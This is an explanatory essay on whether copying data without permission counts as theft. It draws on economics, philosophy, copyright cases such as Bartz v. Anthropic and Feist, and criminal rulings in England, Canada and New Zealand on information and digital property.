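# Information as property: whether copying data without permission is theft, and how legal systems differ

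## What happens when data is copied, and which laws can apply?

Unauthorised copying means copying a text, a song, a program or a body of data without the permission of whoever claims a right over its content. Many people call it theft or piracy. The comparison with ordinary theft is awkward because copying a novel, unlike taking a bicycle, does not deprive the owner of the original. Philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about how much that difference matters, and legal systems treat it differently. The dispute has grown since companies began to train AI models on large collections of other people's writing and pictures. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a 2023 call for public comment drew more than 10,000 replies, and dozens of lawsuits were pending in the United States by May 2025.

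### Information goods, works and copies

Novels, songs, programs and datasets are information goods. Their value lies in their content, and anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost. Economists describe goods by two properties, which Romer (1990) defines in *Endogenous Technological Change*, a paper on why economies grow. A good is rivalrous (Romer's term is "rival") when one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable when its owner can keep others from using it. A bicycle is both, while basic scientific research is neither. A parking space at a shopping centre is rivalrous but in practice not excludable, since guarding it would cost more than the space is worth. Information goods are not rivalrous, because any number of people can use them at once, but they are often excludable, because their owners can shut some people out.

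Romer gives the example of a hard disk drive. Engineers spend 10,000 hours on the design, and a factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the same design. The paper or disk that holds a design is rivalrous, but Romer says that making another copy costs a trivial amount compared with creating the design, and that his argument does not require the cost to be exactly zero.

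Rivalry depends on the nature of a good, so no statute can make a poem rivalrous. Excludability depends on both technology and law. A software firm can encrypt its code, or a legislature can forbid others to copy it.

Copyright law distinguishes a work, which is the abstract content, from a copy, which is one physical or digital instance of it. The U.S. Code, the compilation of American federal statutes, defines copies as material objects in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it "for a period of more than transitory duration". A congressional report printed alongside the U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright* (2001) explains that a book is therefore not a work of authorship but a particular kind of copy. Under the U.S. Code's *Ownership of copyright as distinct from ownership of material object*, a person who buys a copy gains no right in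 the work, so the buyer of a paperback may lend or destroy it but may not print another.

### One novel's way through AI training

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models in 2024 over nine books, including Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night*. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in unusual detail how the company obtained books and what it did with them.

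Anthropic acquired this novel both by downloading it and by buying it. In early 2021 one of its founders downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew other people had assembled without permission. The company then downloaded at least five million books from Library Genesis that June and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. *The Lost Night* was in all three collections, so Anthropic's library held three downloaded copies of it. From 2024 the company also bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand, and the novel was among them. The purchase itself made no copy, but contractors then made one by stripping off the binding and scanning the pages into a PDF file. They threw the paper away.

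Anthropic put all these files in a central library that it meant to keep permanently, including the books it had decided never to train on. The U.S. Copyright Office points out that developers make further copies at this stage whenever they move a file between storage systems or convert it to another format. The court did not trace *The Lost Night* by name beyond the library, but it found that at least one book by each of the three authors went through every later stage.

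Anthropic's engineers made a working copy of each book they chose for training. They then made a cleaned copy, without page numbers or running headers, and used that to make a tokenised copy. A token is a number that stands for a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Models are mathematical functions, so they need text in the form of numbers.

During training, the computer copies the tokenised text repeatedly, in batches. At each point in the text, the model computes how probable each possible next token is, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next. It then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves, to make the right token more probable. In the Copyright Office's example, from *Pride and Prejudice*, the adjustment raises the probability of "people" after "There are few".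 By the end, Anthropic had copied each book so many times that, as it admitted, even estimating the number would be impractical.

Some of these batch copies last only moments, and American courts have differed on whether such short-lived copies count as copies under copyright law. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that software was a copy when it stayed in a computer's memory long enough for a technician to diagnose a fault. In 2008 another appeals court found no copy where a buffer held each piece of a television stream for no more than 1.2 seconds. *Position* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026), which argues that developers cannot repair unlawful training after the fact, treats the batch copies as plainly covered by the 1993 ruling. The Copyright Office takes the more careful view, probably rightly, that the answer depends on the model and the hardware. The question may matter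 little, since training also leaves many lasting copies.

The contents of the finished weights are harder to determine. The court assumed, without deciding, that each model kept "compressed" copies of the books it was trained on, as the authors claimed. The Copyright Office considers weights a copy of a book only if the model has memorised a substantial part of the book's protected expression.

The last possible copy is made if a chatbot prints a page of the novel on a user's screen. Nobody alleged this in *Bartz*. Anthropic had put filters between its models and the public, and the authors sued only over copies that their readers would never see.

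Deleting the files after training does not help legally either. The Copyright Office takes this view, as do Utsunomiya and colleagues, who argue that a thief who returns the goods may get a lighter punishment but has still committed theft. Their comparison assumes that copying is like theft, which is disputed. The legal point does not depend on the comparison, because infringement is complete once someone has made the copy.

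### Copyright, and why facts and ideas are free

Copyright can forbid more of these steps than any other rule. In the United States, it gives the owner exclusive rights to reproduce, distribute and adapt a work, and to perform or display it in public. An owner who sues must show a valid copyright and the copying of original elements. The copier then needs a licence or a defence such as fair use, which excuses some unauthorised copying after a court weighs four factors. EU law covers direct and indirect reproduction, whether temporary or permanent, and Japanese law covers storage on a server. The download of *The Lost Night* would therefore count as reproduction in both places too. Both the EU and Japan also have exceptions for analysing works by computer.

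Copyright protects how an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. The American statute excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery" from protection. Anyone may write another novel on the premise of *The Lost Night*, as long as the words and other expressive details are their own.

The leading American case on copying facts is the Supreme Court's decision in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991, published on FindLaw). Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, gave its customers a free directory that listed about 7,700 names alphabetically. Feist was compiling a larger directory, with 46,878 listings, and offered to pay eleven telephone companies for theirs. Only Rural refused, and Feist used its listings anyway. Feist's staff checked 4,935 of them and added street addresses to many, but 1,309 were still identical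 to Rural's, including four fictitious listings that Rural had inserted to detect copying.

Feist had clearly copied without permission, and two lower courts ruled for Rural. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice O'Connor wrote that copyright requires originality, which means that the author created the work independently and with at least a little creativity. The first person to report a fact has discovered it rather than created it, so copyright doesn't cover facts. A collection of facts can qualify if the compiler chose or arranged them in an original way, but the copyright then covers only the choice and arrangement. Rural's list didn't qualify because putting every subscriber in alphabetical order involves no creativity.

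Some earlier courts had protected directories to reward the labour of collecting the information, a theory they called "sweat of the brow", but the Court rejected it. O'Connor granted that it may seem unfair for others to use the results of a compiler's work without paying. But the statute allows this deliberately, because a law that made each newcomer gather the same facts again would waste effort and keep knowledge from spreading.

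*Feist* only partly helps an AI developer. Training a model to state the boiling point of water takes nothing from a chemistry textbook that copyright protects. But training copies the whole book, including its sentences, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic prized books like Bartz's for their creative expression. The court cited an internal document on the value of "good writing".

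### What the other rules catch

A contract can restrict the copying of data that copyright does not protect. In the 1990s, Matthew Zeidenberg bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM from ProCD. As The Laboratorium's *A Clickwrap Sonata* (2007) recounts, he copied all 95 million entries to a website and charged less for access than ProCD charged its commercial customers. He expected to win in court because listings are facts, but he lost because the software came with a licence that restricted copying. The appeals court's opinion, excerpted in the OIL Casebook's *Contracts and Licensing*, holds such licences enforceable unless their terms would be objectionable in any contract. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, however, so someone who found the disc in the street would have owed ProCD nothing under the licence.

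The European Union went further in 1996 and gave database makers a separate right, which protects substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data. The right binds everyone, including people who never signed a contract. It comes close to rewarding labour, which the US Supreme Court had refused to do in *Feist* five years earlier.

Unfair competition law regulates how businesses behave. In 1918 the US Supreme Court let the Associated Press stop a rival agency from copying its fresh bulletins and selling them as news, although nobody could own the events they reported. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it so. This can include a model's weights, the part of a system that developers are most likely to guard, but never a published novel. The law forbids getting the secret by improper means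 or in breach of a duty, but allows people to work it out for themselves. Computer-misuse laws, such as the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, deal with entry into a system, and what the intruder copies there usually matters little.

| Rule | What it protects | Against whom | Does copying alone break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Original expression | Everyone | Yes, unless a licence or exception applies |
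| Trade secret law | Valuable information that its holder keeps secret | People who use improper means or breach a duty | Only if the copying is itself improper or a breach |
| EU database right | Investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data | Everyone | Yes, if the part taken is substantial |
| Unfair competition law | Honest dealing in business | Mainly competitors | Usually not; the conduct must also be unfair |
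| Contract | Whatever the parties agreed | The parties only | Yes, if the terms forbid it |
| Computer-misuse law | Access to computer systems | Anyone without authority to enter | No; unauthorised access breaks it |

One act can break several of these rules. A company that bypasses a password to copy a European news archive might be sued for infringing copyright and the database right and for breaching the site's terms of use. It might also be prosecuted for unauthorized access.

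### Civil wrongs and crimes

Most of these rules create civil wrongs. The injured party sues and must show that its case is more likely true than not. If it wins, it receives damages (a payment for the wrong) or an injunction (an order to stop). The state prosecutes crimes, must prove them beyond reasonable doubt, and punishes them with a fine or prison. Computer misuse is mainly a criminal matter, while copyright infringement can be civil or criminal. In the United States, a person who copies in good faith and by mistake is still liable in a civil suit. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must prove that the infringement was wilful and, in the most common kind of case, that the copier sought commercial gain.

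The word "theft" also appears in civil cases. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for example, Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic's buying a book after taking it from the internet "will not absolve it of liability for the theft", as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) reports. Criminal law defines theft separately, and no one had asked Alsup to apply that definition. He ordered a trial to determine damages, but the parties settled before it took place.

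## Can information be owned in the way a physical object can?

Anyone who calls unauthorised copying theft assumes that the content belonged to somebody. Critics answer that information cannot belong to anyone. Some mean that nobody can possess it, in the sense of holding it and keeping others from it, others that it cannot be property, and others that nobody should have exclusive rights in it, whatever the law calls those rights. Writers often treat these claims as interchangeable, but a person can accept one and reject the rest, as Thomas Jefferson did.

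### Jefferson's candle and Kinsella's lawnmower

In *Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*, a letter of August 1813, Jefferson answered people who thought that inventors had a natural and inheritable right to their inventions. He wrote that by nature nobody has a separate property even in an acre of land. A man owns it while he occupies it, and his ownership ends when he leaves. Stable ownership, in Jefferson's view, is "the gift of social law" and comes late in the progress of society. Ideas are even harder to own. A person can keep an idea to himself, but once he reveals it, everyone who hears it has it and cannot get rid of it. He has no less of the idea because others share it, just as someone who lights a candle from Jefferson's "receives light without darkening me".

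He concluded that inventions cannot by nature be property, but then accepted that society may encourage inventors by giving them an exclusive right to the profits, if it finds this convenient. He doubted that it was, since countries without patents seemed to him as inventive as England. But he objected only to the claim of natural ownership, and he had just said that stable ownership of land isn't natural either. The letter therefore gives little support to the view that land is genuine property and copyright merely a legal invention.

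Stephan Kinsella, an American patent lawyer who wants to abolish patents and copyright, built a fuller argument on the same observation in *Against Intellectual Property* (2001). He starts from the purpose of property, which is to prevent fights over things that two people cannot both use as they please, such as a field. If a man could instantly conjure up a new lawnmower, a neighbour who took the old one would deprive him of nothing, and Kinsella would not call it theft. Copying the words of a book likewise leaves the author with both the book and the words, so Kinsella sees no conflict for a property right to prevent.

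Kinsella adds that such a right can only work by restricting what other people do with their own things. Copyright lets an author forbid strangers to put certain words on their own paper with their own ink, or on their own computers. In effect, the author becomes part-owner of everyone else's paper. Kinsella (2026), in *The Problem with Intellectual Property*, compares this to a negative servitude, a right to stop neighbours from using their own land in some way. Neighbours can agree to such a restriction, but the copier has not agreed to the author's.

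In *Abundance, Rights, and Interests*, the philosopher Kenneth Himma (2005) disputes the idea that information is abundant. He argues that a resource is scarce when less of it is available than people want. Every possible novel may exist in some abstract sense, but readers can only read the ones that somebody has written, and writing them uses up hours of a finite life. This shows that new works are scarce, but it doesn't fully answer Kinsella's point, because a person who copies an existing work leaves no fewer copies of it for others.

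Himma's better reply is that non-rivalry alone gives nobody a claim to a work. If it did, a composer would have to hand over a song she had never performed as soon as somebody asked for it, and few opponents of copyright would go that far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property* reports a similar reply from the philosopher Adam Moore, who points out that a person's financial records are non-rivalrous too. Both examples involve secrets, so they apply less to published novels, but they do refute the principle that everyone may use anything that everyone can use at once.

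The complaint about paper and ink is weaker than it looks, because all property restricts what other people may do with their own things. For example, a homeowner's right in a window limits what the neighbours may do with their hammers. Kinsella could answer that copying, unlike breaking a window, damages nothing, but this repeats the scarcity argument, and the complaint about paper and ink adds little to it.

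### Numbers, novels and debts

Another argument against owning information is that information is abstract. Some philosophers think that a novel such as *A Tale of Two Cities*, as distinct from its copies, is an abstract object, like the number 2, and that abstract objects cannot act on material things or be acted on by them. Nobody can take hold of an abstract object, so according to this argument, nobody can possess or own one.

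Philosophers often frame this question in terms of types and tokens, which correspond to the works and copies of copyright law. Gamrot (2021), in *On Type Creation and Ownership*, credits the philosopher James Wilson with the view that this distinction captures the nature of intellectual property. Someone who claims a type claims control over every token that anyone will ever make, whereas the owner of one token owns only some paper and ink.

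Wojciech Gamrot, who teaches at a Polish university of economics, adds that authors do not even create types. He argues that a claim to own a type only works if there is just one of it. Otherwise a copier could say he had taken a second, identical type, just as Friday may catch a wild goat that looks exactly like Crusoe's. But if there is only one, anyone who thinks of it later finds something that already existed, and nobody can prove that it didn't also exist before its supposed creator thought of it. Gamrot supports this with the theory of relativity, under which observers moving at different speeds can disagree about who first thought of a type if the thinkers are far apart in space. The people in his example, however, are light-years apart. Light travels between any two writers on Earth in a fraction of a second, so if one finishes her novel a day before the other, all observers will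 agree on the order.

Copyright avoids most of this puzzle because it does not depend on who reached the type first. A poet who wrote the same lines as Robert Frost without having read them would not infringe. The law forbids copying, which is an ordinary physical act. In a passage reproduced by C4SIF (2025), a website that collects criticism of intellectual property, the legal theorist James Penner argues that intellectual property rights put everyone under a duty not to do something, such as copying an original work, and have no direct connection to any thing, "tangible or intangible". If Penner is right, it doesn't matter that nobody can physically hold the novel itself.

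Lawyers have long accepted that property need not be physical. A creditor can sell a debt, and a shareholder can leave shares to her children. But these examples only partly support the case for copyright. Debts, unlike information, are rivalrous, since a creditor who sells a debt can no longer collect it. Each debt also binds a particular debtor, while copyright binds everyone.

A more ambitious reply defines property by exclusion. Waldron (1993), in *From Authors to Copiers*, separates the right to use a thing, which everybody has in a public park, from the right to keep other people from using it. Only the second makes a right private. By this definition, a legislature that lets a novelist stop others from printing her novel has given her property. Kinsella agrees that ownership is a right to exclude but insists that exclusion is always physical, so only "conflictable" things, which people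 can clash over, can have owners. The two disagree about how to define property, and neither can compel the other to accept his definition.

### Does one claim lead to the next?

Information could be property even if nobody could possess it, because debts are property and cannot be possessed. People can also possess some information. Even Jefferson accepted that a person exclusively possesses an idea until he reveals it, and trade secret law relies on that exclusive possession.

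Even if information cannot be property, legislators might still have good reason to grant exclusive rights over it under another name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests "intellectual content rights". A book from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute in Virginia, calls copyright an "intellectual privilege" and a policy tool that the law should keep only if it promotes the general welfare. Conversely, the fact that the law can make something property is not a reason to do so. Parliament could, for example, make the letter E somebody's property.

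Someone who thinks nobody should have exclusive rights in information has to argue for that from the interests of authors, readers and copiers, because neither the nature of abstract objects nor the meaning of "property" settles the question.

### Where does a novel end?

A more practical objection is that information has no boundaries. Kinsella wants property to have borders that everyone can see, because people can respect it only if they can tell where it begins. A field can be fenced, but it is much harder to say how different a new story must be from *The Catcher in the Rye* before J.D. Salinger's copyright stops applying. Kinsella notes that a court may forbid a sequel. Physical copies have boundaries, but these don't protect the author, because someone copying the work in another town never crosses them. Gamrot remarks that if those boundaries extended to each new copy, tattooists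 would come to own their customers' bodies.

Kinsella thinks the limits the law sets are arbitrary. An engineer can patent a better mousetrap, but Einstein could not have patented E=mc². Patents last 20 years from filing and an individual author's copyright lasts 70 years after death, but nobody can show that 19 or 71 years would be wrong. Kinsella thinks removing the limits would be worse, since people would then need permission from Edison's heirs to use a light bulb. He gives the example of Andrew Galambos, a libertarian who reportedly put a nickel in a box whenever he said "liberty", as a royalty for Thomas Paine's descendants.

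Arbitrary limits are common in law, though, and few people would abolish elections because the voting age could as well be 17 or 19. A more serious problem is that the limits of copyright are unclear. Reasonable judges can disagree about whether a borrowed character is protected expression or a free idea. This uncertainty is a strong argument against broad claims over plots or styles, but it hardly matters when someone downloads a complete novel, because the copy clearly includes protected expression.

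### What authors might deserve

The oldest positive case for ownership comes from John Locke, who argued in 1690 that people own themselves and their labour. He held that they come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them, provided that they leave "enough and as good" for others. Moore (2012), in *A Lockean Theory of Intellectual Property Revisited*, applies this to a recipe for spicy noodles that a cook invents after weeks of failures. Her effort gives her a weak claim to control the recipe, which becomes a property right if her control leaves nobody worse off than they were immediately before she took control. Moore calls this a "no harm, no foul" principle. He reasons that other people cannot complain about being kept from the recipe, because without her they had no recipe to lose.

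Robert Nozick, a defender of property, asked why mixing one's labour with an unowned thing isn't just a way of losing the labour. Pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea, he suggested, would not make him the owner of the sea. Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and legal scholar, argues that Locke's reasons for private property do not carry over to intellectual works. People can make full use of a poem while it remains common to all, whereas an apple feeds nobody until one person takes and eats it.

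Edwin Hettinger, another philosopher, argues that authors work with skills, tools and earlier inventions that society gave them, so they cannot claim the whole product as their own. Moore replies that, by this reasoning, no student would deserve a grade. He also uses grades to explain how effort creates a claim, but the comparison weakens his case, because a student who deserves the top mark cannot sell it or forbid others to earn the same one. Similarly, an author might deserve payment or credit without deserving decades of control over the work.

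Moore's test of harm also works better for copyright than for patents. Narveson (2022), in *Privacy, Intellectual Property, and Rights*, imagines a mathematician who makes a discovery and another who makes the same one a year later. He doubts that the first one's right should shut out the second. An inventor whom a patent bars from using his own discovery is worse off than if the earlier inventor had done nothing. Copyright avoids this problem because it lets people use what they have created independently.

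Himma bases the author's claim on time. An author has a limited number of hours in her life, and Himma thinks that respecting her life includes not wasting the hours she spends on a book. But copying does not usually waste them. An author whose novel a million people copy and love has not wasted her time, even if she is badly paid. Himma's argument, like Moore's, supports some reward more clearly than it supports a right to forbid copying. Moore still defends that right, and Schwartz (2026), in *Professor advocates for intellectual property rights in world of AI*, describes a new book in which he does so with AI models in mind.

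A different tradition, going back to Hegel, treats a work as an extension of its author's personality. Suppose Friday buys a painting by Crusoe at a garage sale, draws moustaches on the figures and hangs it in his window. Friday owns the canvas, yet many people would feel he has wronged Crusoe by misrepresenting him. Justin Hughes, the legal scholar who did most to revive this theory in the 1980s, pointed out that it has limits because a customer list or a new safety pin shows no trace of anyone's personality. Goold and Simon (2025) argue in *IP's Pluralism Puzzle* that personality may explain why an author should get credit for her work and be able to object to its mutilation, but not why she should control exact copies of it after publication.

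The arguments may be stronger together, since people reasonably trust a conclusion more when several plausible arguments lead to it, as Palmer (1990) notes in *Are Patents and Copyrights Morally Justified?*. But Goold and Simon looked for an explicit defence of intellectual property on several grounds and found only four scholars who had come close to offering one. They judged that these defences tend to end up relying on a single ground, and so face all the usual objections to it.

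### A book that costs 20,000 to write

American and British law mostly rests on incentives instead. The argument is that people will not write books if anyone can copy them for nothing. An example shows the strength of this argument and its drawback. Suppose a book costs 20,000 to write, including the value of the author's time, and nothing to copy. One thousand readers value it at 30 each, and another thousand value it at 10. If they all read it, they gain 40,000 in total, twice what the book cost, so it is worth writing.

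Without an exclusive right, rival sellers undercut one another until copies are almost free. The author earns nothing, and if she expects this and needs the money, she doesn't write the book. An exclusive right lets her choose her price. At 10 she sells 2,000 copies and just covers her costs. At 30 she sells only 1,000 but makes a profit of 10,000, so she charges 30. The other thousand readers get no copy, although it would cost nothing to give them one.

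| Arrangement | People who read the book | Author's profit | Readers' gain after paying | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No right, book not written | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive right, price 30 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Exclusive right, price 10 | 2,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| No right, author writes anyway | 2,000 | −20,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Taxpayers pay the author 20,000, copies free | 2,000 | 0 | 20,000 after tax | 20,000 |

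The exclusive right is better than no book but captures only half the possible gain. If the author could charge each group what the book is worth to it, as publishers try to do with hardbacks and later paperbacks, everybody would read it and she would keep all 20,000. To do that, she would have to tell the groups apart and stop the cheap copies from reaching readers who would pay more. A right that expires also helps, since the second thousand can read the book once it is free.

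The result depends on the numbers. The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that being first to market, together with secrecy and extra services, often pays creators enough without any exclusive right. If the author in the example could sell 700 copies at 30 before the copiers caught up, she would take in 21,000 and cover her costs. Everyone else could then read the book for free, and the total gain would be 20,000, twice what the exclusive right produces. If the book cost 35,000 to write, even the exclusive right would not cover her costs if she charged every reader the same price, because she would take in at most 30,000.

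Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, objected in *Property, Intellectual Property, and Free Riding* (2005) to treating everyone who benefits without paying as a wrongdoer. People enjoy the flowers in their neighbours' gardens without being charged. He argued that a creator needs to recover her costs but isn't entitled to every benefit her work brings. The book example partly supports him. If the thousand readers who value the book at 10 copy it without permission while the author charges 30, she loses no sales and they gain 10,000. But she can't easily tell them from the readers who would have paid 30, and if those readers also copy it, her income disappears. How many copiers would otherwise have paid is an empirical question.

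Paying authors through contracts alone, without giving them rights enforceable against everyone, can be difficult because a buyer can't judge what a piece of information is worth until she knows it, and once she knows it, she has no need to pay. Kenneth Arrow described this problem, which economists now call the information paradox, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). An exclusive right removes much of the difficulty, because an inventor with a patent can reveal the invention and still charge for its use. Some sellers can manage without one. Moore's cook can let customers taste the noodles, which proves the value of the recipe without revealing it, and novelists can offer a sample chapter. But a person selling a single fact has nothing to show a buyer except the fact itself.

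Arrow also saw a drawback to exclusive rights. Existing information would be used most efficiently if it were free apart from the cost of sending it, but then nobody would profit from producing it. He favoured public funding for much research, as Hettinger later did for intellectual work in general. In the table, a grant does as well as any other arrangement. But a real government would have to guess in advance which books were worth 20,000, whereas an author with a copyright risks her own time. Some economists propose awarding prizes later, once officials can see how useful a work has been.

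Moore also offers an argument that does not depend on total welfare. He imagines two creators who can each copy the other's work. Each does best by copying while the other refrains, but if both copy, neither can sell to the other, and both lose the chance to recover their costs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Moore concludes that self-interest alone should lead both to want rules against copying. That may hold between two novelists or two software firms. It is less persuasive for the many people who only read, because they give up free copies and have no works of their own to protect.

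It is hard to find out whether intellectual property does more good than harm. The economist Fritz Machlup wrote in 1958 that nobody could say with certainty whether the patent system benefited society on balance, though he did not think this was a reason to abolish it. Goold and Simon still find too little evidence that people are better off with intellectual property than without it. Effects also differ between industries, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so a rule that suits new drugs may be a bad one for poems. Incentives are the best reason for exclusive rights in published works, but they justify only as much protection as it takes to get the works made.

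### A British test for digital things

English law has recently had to decide which digital things can be property. Yang (2025) explains in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* that it traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property. Things in possession are physical objects, such as a bicycle. Things in action are rights that a person can enforce only by going to court, such as a debt. A bitcoin is neither, because it has no physical form and nobody owes its holder anything.

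Parliament dealt with this in the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which has one substantive section and came into force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 2 December 2025. It provides that a thing "is not prevented from being the object of personal property rights merely because" it falls into neither category. This removes one objection and leaves the courts to decide which digital things qualify. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2026) describes the Act as creating a third category, which goes further than the Act's wording.

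The Act contains no test, but the courts have older ones. In 1965 the House of Lords said that property must be definable, identifiable by other people, capable of passing to them, and reasonably permanent. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales and whose recommendations Parliament followed closely, also gave weight to whether a thing is rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it limits other people's ability to use it at the same time. The European Audiovisual Observatory wrongly defines the word as "desirable or wanted". Millions of people may want a pop song, but it isn't rivalrous, because they can all play it at once.

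A bitcoin is rivalrous, unlike a music file, though both consist of data. When someone sends a bitcoin, the network records the transfer and the sender can't spend it again, whereas someone who sends a song still has it. The private key that controls a bitcoin is a long number that many people can know, but only one of them can spend the coin. A thief who copies the key and uses it therefore deprives the owner of the bitcoin, while someone who copies a song leaves the owner's copy in place.

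The song is still protected, because an earlier statute, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, expressly makes copyright a property right. Unlike the song, copyright passes the test, because a songwriter who sells her copyright no longer has it, although she and everyone else can still sing the song.

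## Does taking a copy meet the legal definition of theft?

Something that counts as property in a civil court may fall outside the criminal definition of theft. In England, section 1 of the Theft Act 1968 defines a thief as someone who dishonestly "appropriates property belonging to another" and intends to deprive that person of it permanently. Many other common-law countries have similar definitions.

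Suppose a dinner guest copies an unpublished manuscript from a novelist's laptop to his own memory stick and leaves the laptop as he found it. If he knew she would object, a jury could easily find him dishonest. The file belongs to her, because under the Act a thing belongs to anyone who has possession or control of it. It is less obvious that he appropriated it. The old offence of larceny required taking a thing and carrying it away, and the guest carried away only his own memory stick. The Act is broader and covers any assumption of an owner's rights, which arguably include deciding who may make copies.

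The prosecutor would struggle to prove the other two elements. A court would have to accept that the file, or the text in it, is property. Even then, the guest did not intend to deprive the novelist of it, since she still has the file and can go on writing. If he had deleted her only copy as he left, he would have meant to deprive her of it, and the case would depend on whether the file was property. If he had taken the laptop, he would have been guilty of stealing it, whether or not the file was property.

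### An exam paper, some films and 705 billion gold pieces

The leading English case on information is *Oxford v Moss* (1979). A student in Liverpool obtained the proof of an exam he was about to sit, read it and gave it back. Because he had always meant to return the paper, the prosecutor charged him with stealing the confidential information on it. The magistrate dismissed the charge, and two High Court judges agreed that confidential information is not "intangible property" under the Theft Act.

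Some criminal lawyers think the prosecutor should have charged the student with stealing the exam paper itself. The Act treats borrowing as theft when it amounts to an outright taking, and an exam paper is useless to a university once a candidate has read it. But this argument rarely helps the owners of published works. In *R v Lloyd* (1985), a cinema projectionist lent films for a few hours to accomplices, who made master tapes for pirate videos. The appeal judges quashed the convictions because the cinema could still show the returned films to paying audiences, even though the pirate tapes might cost the films' owners a great deal.

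The judges in *Oxford v Moss* gave few reasons. The Court of Appeal gave the fullest account of the rule almost fifty years later, in *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026). Lakeman worked for Jagex, the developer of the online game *Old School RuneScape*. Prosecutors allege that in 2018 he broke into 68 players' accounts, removed about 705 billion "gold pieces", the game's currency, and sold them outside the game. Jagex put their value at £543,123. Before any trial, the defence argued that gold pieces were not property, and the Crown Court judge agreed. He reasoned that they were not rivalrous because their supply was infinite and new players could grow rich without taking anything from existing ones.

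The Court of Appeal reversed this ruling in January 2026. A player's gold, like paper clips, is interchangeable and can be made in unlimited quantities, but a person cannot use hers while someone else is using it. Jagex's terms said that virtual currency was not the player's private property and that the company could delete it, but this did not help Lakeman. English courts likewise convict people of stealing illegal drugs from dealers, although no civil court would help a dealer get them back. The judges therefore gave the civil law of property, including the 2025 Act on digital assets, only a minor role in their decision.

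On one interpretation of the Theft Act, property is anything that people would normally describe as capable of being stolen, unless there is a good reason to exclude it. One exclusion is "pure information", meaning knowledge. Knowledge exists in people's heads whether or not anyone writes it down, and a person who passes it on still has it.

The first of these reasons does not apply to the novelist's manuscript, which exists on her laptop, but the second does. The Court of Appeal also distinguished the gold pieces from the data that represents them. Someone could copy that data to another computer without gaining any gold to spend in the game, much as copying a banknote's serial number doesn't produce a second banknote. The judges said that the data as such is not rivalrous, and that any value it has as data comes from intellectual property law. Someone who copies a manuscript, by contrast,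 gets everything that makes the original worth reading, though the author keeps it too.

The ruling leaves prosecutors a little room to argue that a file is property, because the judges declined to make rivalry a strict requirement in criminal law and people do say that hackers "stole" files. But even if a court agreed that a file was property, prosecutors would still have to prove that the defendant intended to deprive the owner of it permanently. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Permission to Appeal* (2026), three justices refused in June to hear Lakeman's appeal because it raised no arguable point of law. Such refusals set no precedent, and none of these rulings decided whether Lakeman took the gold.

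The Court of Appeal also doubted that anyone can steal a copyright, but did not decide the point. Parliament has created separate offences for infringement, such as making unauthorised copies for sale. Some of these offences carry a maximum sentence of ten years, while the maximum for theft in England is seven.

### A hotel's staff list and a bar's video

The Supreme Court of Canada reached a similar result in 1988. According to PastPaperHero's *R. v. Stewart*, a summary for law students, a union was trying to organise workers at a Toronto hotel, but the hotel refused to provide their names, addresses and telephone numbers. Wayne Stewart, who believed he was acting for the union, offered a security guard money for the details. The guard reported him, and prosecutors charged Stewart with counselling theft and fraud. Both sides agreed that the guard would not have taken any physical list.

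The Canadian theft provision then covered "anything whether animate or inanimate" and applied to temporary as well as permanent deprivation. The court still unanimously restored Stewart's acquittal. Copying the list would have ended its confidentiality but left the hotel with all the information. Justice Antonio Lamer reasoned that people enjoy confidentiality but do not own it, so nobody can deprive them of it in the sense that theft requires. The fraud charge failed partly because the hotel had no plan to exploit the list commercially.

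The judges were also reluctant to create a new crime themselves. As Canadian Lawyer InHouse quotes him, Lamer wrote, "Criminal law is designed to prevent wrongs against society as a whole." He thought that protecting confidential information meant weighing interests beyond those of the two parties. Mondaq's *The Past and Future of Canada’s Criminalization of Trade Secret Theft* notes that the court saw some need for criminal protection but left the matter to Parliament.

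In *Jonathan Dixon v R* (2015), New Zealand's highest court, the Supreme Court, called copied files property, but for an offence other than theft. The files were security-camera footage of Mike Tindall, vice-captain of the England rugby squad, with a woman in a Queenstown bar during the 2011 World Cup. Dixon worked for the bar's security contractor. He had a receptionist compile the clips on a computer, moved the compilation to his USB stick and deleted it from the computer. When he failed to sell it to foreign media, he posted it on YouTube.

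Prosecutors charged him with dishonestly accessing a computer system and thereby obtaining property. New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that the footage was not property, because it saw no real difference between a computer file, which is a stored sequence of bytes, and pure information. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that digital files can be identified, have value and can be transferred to others. They also physically change whatever stores them, which is why a disk can fill up. The court did not reconsider the rule that pure information is not property, because the prosecution had not asked it to.

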